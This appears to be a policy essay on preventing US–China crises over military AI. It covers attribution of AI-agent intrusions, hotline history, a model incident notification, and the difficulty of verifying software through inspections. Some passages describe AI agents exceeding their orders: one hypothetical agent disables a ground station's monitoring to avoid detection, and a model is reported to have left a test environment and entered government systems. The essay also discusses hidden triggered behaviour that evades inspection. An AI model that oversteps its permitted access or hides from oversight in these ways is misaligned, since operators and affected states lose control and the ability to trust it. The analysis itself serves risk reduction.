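An attack through a computer network can leave much more doubt about who was responsible than a clash between two uncrewed boats, where each navy at least knows whose boat the other one was. Suppose that during a tense week, the ground station that receives data from a country's early-warning satellites goes silent for four minutes. Technicians discover that an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without constant supervision, has entered the station's network from servers in a rival country. American and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that leaders in such a case might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked them.

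### Four explanations for one intrusion

The agent may have malfunctioned. Perhaps the rival uses software that traces intruders and cuts them off, and the software mistook routine traffic from the ground station for an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai fears that one side's defensive software could respond automatically and the other side could retaliate before understanding what had happened.

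Someone else may have hijacked the agent or routed an attack through the rival's servers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, partly through servers in the Middle East. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

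An agent may also exceed its instructions. A spy agency might tell it to copy documents from a military network, and the agent might, without being asked, disable the ground station's monitoring system to avoid detection. AI companies disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had left test environments and entered outside systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes one case from that June. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A similar intrusion into a Chinese military network would have been much harder to explain than this one, which involved an American ally.

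Finally, the rival's leaders may have ordered the attack and plan to blame the software.

In the first few minutes, the victim would see much the same thing in all four cases. Investigators can compare code, find out who paid for the servers and question informants, but this often takes weeks. The rival government can learn more in less time, because it can ask its own armed forces whether they ordered the operation and tell them to stop. But it may not know at first either, particularly if the agent belongs to a company or somebody has stolen it.

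### How the existing lines work

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link. It was often called the red telephone but carried typed text by cable, with a radio circuit as backup. Leaders wrote in their own languages, which reduced the risk of hasty translation, and writing gave them time to choose their words. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis.

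One early use of the hotline closely resembles an AI incident. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Israel said the attack was a mistake. American aircraft took off from a carrier and headed towards the ship. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

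Leaders do not need to handle every routine notice. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Officers staff the centres around the clock and exchange messages in agreed formats, mostly about missile tests and other events the two sides have promised to report. The link has stayed in use even when relations were very bad. Russia says it used the link in November 2024 to warn the United States 30 minutes before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

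A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never got to the crews of Russia's warning radars. They reported a possible missile attack, and aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended these arrangements to computer attacks. They linked the two countries' computer emergency teams to share technical data on malicious software, allowed the risk reduction centres to carry questions about cyber incidents, and set up a direct telephone line between a White House official and one in Russia's Security Council. On 31 October 2016 the United States reportedly used the risk reduction centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the warning but denied interfering,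 and the communication link could not settle a dispute in which the United States thought Russia was lying.

### Calls that nobody answered

After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States.

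According to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a reckless driver, because they think American forces would take more risks near China if they felt safer.

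Even neighbours that use a hotline regularly may fail to use it after an accident. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed about seven minutes after launch. The two armies have had a hotline since 1971, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, then in August dismissed three air force officers for breaking procedure. Pakistan did not retaliate. It would have found an accident much harder to believe in May 2025, when India was attacking its air bases with BrahMos missiles.

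### Proposals from the expert dialogue

Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published their proposals in September 2026, about two weeks before President Xi visited Washington. Both take part in a US–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure.

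Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase to justify very different levels of autonomy. A dedicated military hotline would let either government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

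The hotline would be useful even if both governments accepted the red lines, since an agent that exceeds its instructions may also cross a red line. "Still under investigation" is probably the most valuable of the three answers, because it may be the only one a government can honestly give in the first minutes. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

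US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and at the Beijing summit of May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan writes that American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. China's commerce ministry said the first such dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

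Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that his summit with Xi in Washington ended without a formal agreement on AI. Instead, each government published its own account of what the two sides had settled.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout and placed the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

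President Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence," and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The difference in wording may be harmless, but if American officials came to apply the term only to the most advanced models, an accident with a simple targeting program could be reportable for Beijing and not for Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

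ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Because soldiers would run this arrangement, it may be more useful than the AI channel for military incidents. Two days after accounts of the summit appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

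On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes still found no public explanation of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

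Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews summarized their difference in that day's headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent called the leaders' agreement on human involvement in military decisions a major achievement, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the incident channel.

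It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But by early December there was no public sign of a separate session, any results from one, or a working channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments also have to decide which officials will run the channel. The plan came out of trade talks, but treasury and commerce officials do not control military networks. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington, AsiaOne reports, several agencies share responsibility for it. An American duty officer with an urgent question about a rogue agent may therefore not know whom to call in Beijing, and a Chinese officer could have the same problem calling Washington.

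### False news and forged messages

Leaders in a crisis also hear a great deal from outside official channels. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fabricated video showed the Pakistani army's spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, later said his forces had spent about 15% of their time countering false stories. Much of the false material was old footage or scenes from video games, so AI made an existing problem worse.

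Officers checking false reports have less time for real ones. A public that believes its side is winning may object to a ceasefire. Leaders who have seen convincing fakes may also dismiss a genuine recording, such as a rival's statement that a strike was an accident.

Forged messages to leaders are more dangerous than fake videos aimed at the public. In November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted the real minister, who denied making the call. The caller had relied on a convincing manner, but software can now copy a particular person's voice. In June 2025, somebody used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers.

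In May 2025, the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies was much more reliable than the news. On 10 May, Pakistan's head of military operations used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing. It is hard for an outsider to fake a call on a familiar line between two known offices.

### A model notification

A usable notification needs a trigger that duty officers can apply quickly. The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war offers a good starting point because its obligation to notify depends on what an event could lead to, whatever the cause. Each side must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. "AI incident" would be a worse trigger because a victim often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

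An agreement on AI could require a government to send a notice whenever software belonging to its armed forces or its companies has entered or damaged certain foreign systems without an order. These could include nuclear command and warning networks, systems used by forces operating close to each other, and services whose failure could kill people. The threshold for sending a notice has to be high. If foreign software probed a country's military networks 10,000 times a day and officers reported only 1% of the probes, they would still handle 100 notices a day and could easily miss the one that mattered.

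Either side should be able to send the first message. A government that discovers its own AI agent's mistake can warn the victim before the damage becomes obvious, and a victim that notices first can ask what happened. Round-the-clock centres like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 would suit this work better than a leaders' hotline. Companies would also have to alert their own governments quickly so that duty officers can notify the other side.

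The officers need authority to reply without waiting for a minister. If Freeman is right, Beijing would find this difficult. As a compromise, leaders could approve a few fixed phrases in advance, such as "we have received your question and are investigating", and let officers use them freely. The table shows what the rival's first full reply might look like after the ground station incident.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
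|---|---|
| Type of message | Reply to your question of 02:18 GMT |
| Event | Loss of satellite data at your ground station, 02:14 to 02:18 |
| Status (choose one) | Accidental; unauthorized; not ours; **under investigation** |
| Order | We know of no order to attack this station |
| Action taken | At 02:26 we halted all agents that could reach it |
| Request | Please confirm that the activity has stopped |
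| Technical data | Network addresses that the agent may have used |
| Next message | 03:14, or sooner if we learn more |

Fixed options in both languages would save time on translation. The sender would not have to explain what the agent had been doing, because many such agents would be used for spying and no government would admit that on a form. The two sides should also agree that a notice is not an admission of legal liability. Technical details can be limited at first. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with information that reveals nothing sensitive.

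The centres should guard against forgery by using encrypted text on a dedicated link instead of ordinary voice calls. They could exchange encryption keys in person, number every message and confirm the most urgent ones through a military attaché. The link should not depend on a network that the agent might be attacking. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, has a project called CATALINK to build a more resilient crisis communication system. Frequent tests, like the hourly ones on the 1963 line, would also show whether anyone was at the other end.

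### How fast the message must arrive

The times in this example are invented and assume that both centres work well.

| Minutes after the data stop | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ground station goes silent |
| 3 | Technicians find the agent |
| 4 | The data return, and the victim's centre sends a question |
| 5 | The rival's centre acknowledges it |
| 12 | The rival halts every agent that could reach the station |
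| 15 | The rival sends its first full reply |
| 20 | The victim's technicians confirm that the activity has stopped |
| 60 | The rival sends an update |

Once the military has detected and assessed a missile attack, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide on a response. If other sensors appeared to show missiles during the silence, a full reply after 15 minutes might come too late. The stray missile that India fired in 2022 would have landed before the rival's officers in this example had halted anything. Two automated cyber defences could attack each other within seconds.

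A notification therefore cannot replace a second source of warning or a ban on automatic retaliation. It is more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to raise alert levels or retaliate the next morning. The rival could also save minutes by reporting first. If its monitoring caught the agent immediately, its warning might arrive while the victim's technicians were still looking for a broken cable.

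### Could a guilty state use the channel to lie?

A government that had ordered the attack could send the same reassuring message as an innocent one and continue the attack while the victim waited. Leaders have lied over hotlines before. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan leader. Carter publicly called the claim false.

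A victim should give reassuring words little weight by themselves. Suppose it thinks that there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that 90% of innocent governments would send a prompt reassurance, but that 60% of guilty ones would too. Once the message arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls only to 22%:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

An action the victim can check is better evidence. Suppose the rival also promises to halt its agents, and the intrusion then stops. If 90% of innocent governments would halt their agents but only 10% of guilty ones would, because halting them means giving up the attack, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 5%. The victim still has to be careful, since a guilty government would lose little by stopping once it had achieved its aim or hidden a second way in.

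Under the same assumptions, if no reassurance arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate rises from 30% to 63%, although the officers at the other end may only be waiting for permission to speak. An unanswered question could therefore be more dangerous with a channel that both sides expect to work than without one. This is a strong reason to let duty officers acknowledge a question on their own authority.

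A government that lies also risks losing the channel before it needs help itself, perhaps because one of its own agents is out of control in a rival's nuclear network. That risk might restrain a government that expects to deal with its rival for years, but hardly one that is about to start a war. The rules should therefore never require a victim to stop defending itself while it waits for an answer. It could disconnect the ground station, rely on radar and move its forces to safety. If it can still retaliate an hour later, a lie that delays it by an hour gains the attacker little. A country that could not survive such a delay would have good reason to distrust any message, and it needs better protected forces more than a hotline.

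## Transparency and verification

Transparency means that a state tells or shows others something about its forces, and verification means that the others can check whether it is true. A government can more easily believe a message sent during a crisis if it already knows something about the sender's forces. For example, a duty officer can better judge a strange report about a neighbour's drones after reading the neighbour's rules for them, watching them at a demonstration and receiving notice of last month's exercise. Governments have to share this information in peacetime.

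European governments developed transparency and verification in stages, as Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki on voluntary notices, exchanges of information and observation of major military activities. The Stockholm Document of 1986 included measures that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information. States have hardly reached the 1975 stage with military AI, so the realistic options for now are mostly the least intrusive measures.

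### Policies and declarations

The easiest step is to publish a policy. The US Defense Department published one on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised policy requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but the department can waive the review for urgent military need, which is when a rival would worry most. Other governments can learn from the policy who must approve such weapons, but not how many have passed or failed review. The department could publish those numbers every year without naming the weapons.

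A national declaration is a statement that one government sends to others, preferably in an agreed format. It might say which office reviews military AI, which decisions the state reserves for people, and whether its uncrewed ships can fire without an operator's approval. A common format makes omissions easy to see. States would first need shared terms, since one navy may call a boat "autonomous" that another would call "remotely supervised". Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States, had this problem with cyber operations, and in 2013 they agreed to exchange lists of their national terms and work towards a joint glossary.

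Declarations prove little on their own, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. In 1986 its members agreed to send one another yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For decades, most members did not submit one in a typical year. The Soviet Union submitted declarations while secretly running a vast biological weapons programme. A defector revealed much of it to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Military AI development, like biological weapons work, happens indoors and looks much like civilian research, so a false declaration about it could go undetected for just as long.

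### Adapting the Vienna Document

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, looks for measures that would not require states to give others access to their software. If a state sends an AI-navigated drone to patrol its border, its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether the state's military posture has changed. These questions concern equipment and plans, which the Vienna Document already covers.

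Miotto's recommendations draw on Chapters II, III and IV. The table adds the chapters on notice and observation of exercises.

| Chapter | What it provides for now | How it could cover AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| II. Defence planning | Exchange of doctrine, budgets, procurement and research estimates | Add spending on AI, new equipment that uses it and changes in doctrine | Budgets rarely separate AI from other software |
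| III. Risk reduction | Contact points that explain hazardous incidents | Use them when an AI system strays or misidentifies a target | The state may not yet know the cause |
| IV. Contacts | Demonstrations of new types of major weapons | Demonstrate vehicles and aircraft that use AI | The host decides what to show |
| V. Notification | Notice 42 days before large exercises | Count uncrewed vehicles as well as troops and tanks | States must agree on a threshold |
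| VI. Observation | Foreign observers at the largest exercises | Invite them to exercises with autonomous systems | Armed forces regard this as intrusive |

Under Chapter II, any participant can ask another to clarify what it has submitted. The participants also hold a seminar on military doctrine, where chiefs of defence, diplomats and academics discuss how armed forces are changing. The seminar could be more useful for AI than the written exchange, because a budget line for "maritime data analysis" may alarm a rival, and an admiral who can answer questions about it might reassure that rival.

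For Chapter IV, Miotto imagines a state demonstrating an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and adjusts it on the way. The host would not have to reveal the algorithm or the training data, and many armed forces like to show off new equipment. But the host could show a weaker version, or have someone steer the vehicle by radio. Even an honest demonstration mostly shows what a system can do. A worried neighbour also wants to know what it will not do, which a successful drive around a test track does not show.

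The existing rules on advance notice of military exercises would not cover many exercises with autonomous systems. They apply to exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds, so 300 soldiers could launch 2,000 drones without giving notice. Adding a threshold of, say, 100 uncrewed vehicles operating together would cover such exercises. Neighbours could use satellites and radar to check fairly well whether an exercise took place where and when the host had announced.

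The Vienna Document covers tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft, but not warships or nuclear command systems, and China does not take part. New wording for these chapters would not change that. Miotto also doubts that the participants will amend the document soon, because of Russia's war against Ukraine. The OSCE states could instead adopt voluntary measures, which countries elsewhere could copy. OSCE states agreed on 16 such measures for cyber security between 2013 and 2016, some of them after Russia had seized Crimea. Those measures did not prevent later Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine, so the precedent shows only that hostile states can agree on such texts.

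States could also exchange system cards, which describe what an AI model can do and where it fails. This would be more intrusive than sharing test methods, which would not reveal how any particular system had scored. Miotto considers an exchange of system cards between adversaries unlikely, since a state that listed its software's weaknesses would be telling its rival where to attack.

### Enough monitoring, but not too much

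Inspections have created this problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of it. One state could build a forbidden weapon, and another wants to be sure that it does not. Let *m* be the chance that the second state detects a violation in a given period. An agreement can last only if:

*m*(min) ≤ *m* ≤ *m*(max)

A state gains by cheating when monitoring is below a minimum level. When monitoring exceeds a maximum level, the monitoring state learns so much about the other side's forces that it would gain more by attacking or building weapons to match than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring will work. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the two states need no inspections.

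The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In slightly simplified form, the first state complies if:

[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within the period, *G* is what the state gains if it succeeds, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying. The state loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if monitoring catches the attempt first.

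In an example with invented values, *p* is 20%, *G* is 350, *k* is 10 and *S* is 100. Cheating for a year then gains 60 on average (0.2 × 350 − 10), and the expected loss reaches 60 when *m* is 50%. Suppose also that monitoring at level *m* gives the other state military knowledge worth 60*m*, and that this state would break the agreement if the knowledge were worth more than 42. The maximum level of monitoring is then 70% (42 ÷ 60), so any level between 50% and 70% can support an agreement.

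Small changes can close the gap between the minimum and maximum levels of monitoring. If an attempt to cheat succeeds 25% of the time instead of 20%, the minimum rises to 70%, and only one level of monitoring still works. If inspections reveal twice as much about the rest of the armed forces, the maximum falls to 35%, which is below even the original minimum, so the agreement fails. Military AI probably causes both changes at once, because software can be altered quickly and connects to many other systems.

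The model fits several episodes well. In the 1920s and 1930s, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, since nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the head of its navy feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

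Iraq under Saddam Hussein had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. To convince them, it would have had to open Saddam's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Many American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

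Negotiators can sometimes make inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. For the 1987 treaty, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Changes in leadership can matter as much as better sensors. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, which New Books Network summarizes in *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that uncertainty from changes in leadership or social unrest can make agreements possible.

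The model is probably too optimistic for AI because it assumes that monitoring may miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. Software inspectors would often find code that could serve either a forbidden or an innocent purpose, and a false accusation could damage an agreement as badly as cheating.

### Where AI falls among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring that an agreement needs. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration lowers the maximum level that states will accept, because an inspector who looks at one use learns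 about many others. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements faced few technical obstacles. | Warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements relied on spying or restricted inspections. |
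| **Hard to tell apart** | Plants that make nuclear material. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites. Agreements almost never emerged. |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the lower right cell, which they call the "dead zone". Software for sorting satellite pictures looks the same whether farmers or missile crews use it, and armed forces are putting AI into nearly everything. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are a discouraging precedent. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could expose secrets.

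This is a forecast about AI rather than a finding, because the study left out technologies that only improve other weapons or form part of them, such as microprocessors, and most AI is of this type. Vaynman and Volpe point out that including these technologies would have made the overall pattern look stronger. However, states may simply not have wanted to limit microprocessors.

Technologies also move between the cells. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and a freeze on missiles proposed in 1964 failed over inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles without using inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better satellites, but on either explanation observation had become easier. Particular uses of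 AI could move in the same direction. A large uncrewed submarine with torpedo tubes is easy to tell from a survey vessel, even if nobody can tell their navigation software apart.

AI may also let states see more without anyone's permission. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that emerging technology will affect arms control by changing how well states can monitor one another. A program that counts drones at foreign bases could make an inspection unnecessary. It could also help target those bases, so better monitoring may frighten the country being watched.

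### Why software is hard to inspect

Suppose two navies promise not to let uncrewed boats fire without a person's approval, and inspectors board one of the boats to check. They will not be able to tell from the hardware whether the boat needs that approval, and even if the host lets them examine the program, they may find millions of lines of code and a neural network that nobody fully understands.

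A state cannot prove that it has removed a program, because it could have kept a copy. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the United States and the Soviet Union destroy more than 2,600 missiles. If a treaty banned a program, a navy could delete it from every boat while inspectors watched and still keep a copy on a memory stick.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that a state could also change its software after inspectors leave. An agreement could hardly forbid updates, because the state might need them often for legitimate reasons, such as fixing security flaws.

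The forbidden behaviour may also be present but inactive. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A weapon's forbidden behaviour could similarly stay inactive until a secret signal triggers it. If the signal is a code of 40 binary digits, there are about a trillion possibilities, and inspectors who tried a million at random would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which suggests that watching a system in normal use may sometimes reveal more than a formal inspection.

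### How far technical verification has come

Inspectors could use a cryptographic fingerprint to check whether a boat still ran an approved version of a program, without reading the program itself. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole program, and in practice any change to the program changes the code. Inspectors would record the approved version's fingerprint and later compare it with that of the program on the boat. This would reveal an update, but not what the approved version does in every situation. Inspectors would also have to be sure that they were reading the computer that controlled the gun, and not a harmless one next to it.

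Two other techniques that CNAS discusses are still mostly aspirational. One would let inspectors confirm how a program behaves without seeing private information, much as the sensor at the missile factory was meant to hide the design of permitted missiles. The other would monitor software continuously for changes, or build the restriction into hardware, where it is harder to alter. Both would require a state to accept foreign equipment, or equipment that a rival trusts, inside its weapons. CNAS considers inspection a weak solution until there is a way to deal with software updates made afterward.

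The newer work reports no breakthrough in verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares verifying AI with verifying the 1987 missile treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted, and both sides could test it against known physics. No comparable instrument exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Interpretability research, which examines a neural network's internal workings to determine what it is doing, cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Miotto likewise finds much uncertainty about which tests can show that a military AI system works as its designers intended.

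Limits on something visible would avoid some of these difficulties. For example, CNAS suggests that governments worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties did much the same when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. However, Ukraine and many other countries depend on small armed drones and would refuse such a ban. CNAS also mentions limits on computing infrastructure. Large data centres are easier to find than programs, but a trained program can run on a much smaller computer, including one aboard a drone.

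### Why governments wait

Most arms control deals with weapons that at least one side already has, even though limits should be easiest to agree before armed forces depend on a technology. Canfil's working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised 2026) attributes this delay to secrecy. The leading country hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Because the others hide theirs too, the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually close to deployment or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a race it cannot win.

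Canfil argues that a leading state wants early limits only when it has reason to suspect that its lead will be short, which is unusual. The argument rests on a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850. American officials who expect to stay ahead of China in military AI for ten years will see little reason to negotiate, though that forecast may be wrong.

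Governments can follow each other's commercial progress in AI more easily than progress in most weapons, because companies release models and publish their test scores. They know much less about what each other's armed forces have done with the models. Modest exchanges about military plans and doctrine could therefore do more than reassure, because they might show a leading state that its advantage is smaller than it thinks. However, a state that is behind could exaggerate its progress to create that impression.

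Perry World House says people often overstate some obstacles, including the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new, for which it cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) are more worried about timing. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, they warn that the leading AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules. This objection is stronger against rules on particular AI models than against notice of military exercises.

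Some strategists would rely on threats instead of agreements. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. They would need to know when a rival was getting close, which secrecy hides. A mistaken attack on a data centre could also start the kind of crisis that risk reduction is meant to prevent.

### Which historical limits held

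CNAS compared attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. It counted an attempt as successful if it restrained states, even imperfectly or for a limited time. The weapon's military value had the most influence on whether an attempt succeeded. States have mostly given up poison gas, which causes great suffering and invites retaliation in kind, but nuclear-armed states keep their nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive.

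Clear rules also helped arms control succeed. "No gas" is easy to understand. So is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which still allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others, such as the limits on submarines and aerial bombing, collapsed in wartime. Complicated rules have worked best between two parties in peacetime, as in the American–Soviet missile treaties. A ban on all AI would not meet this standard of clarity, because governments do not agree on what counts as AI. CNAS compares such a ban to a hypothetical promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry.

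Whether a limit was legally binding made almost no difference to whether states complied. They broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War and on bombing in the Second, yet they have followed informal arrangements, such as the Australia Group's export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. CNAS also found that many successful limits had no formal verification system. Examples include the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers and the 1925 protocol against using gas.

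That last finding is encouraging for AI, but it needs qualification. Soldiers notice when an enemy uses gas or blinds them with a laser, so victims can to some extent verify compliance with these rules. But the biological weapons treaty also bans production, which outsiders cannot see, and the Soviet Union violated it for about two decades. The laser ban has not faced a hard test either, since armies with many lethal weapons have had little need for one that blinds.

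CNAS thinks early rules for a technology that is still changing are more likely to last if they concern what a weapon is intended to do rather than technical details, which go out of date. A ban on weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval might outlast several generations of software, while a limit on the size of a neural network could be obsolete within a year.

### Measures that work without verification

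Negotiators can usefully ask what a state would do differently if it believed the other side. If it would change very little, a false statement does little damage. A published policy, a glossary or a doctrine seminar can improve understanding without persuading anyone to lower their guard, so these measures can start immediately, even between governments that distrust each other.

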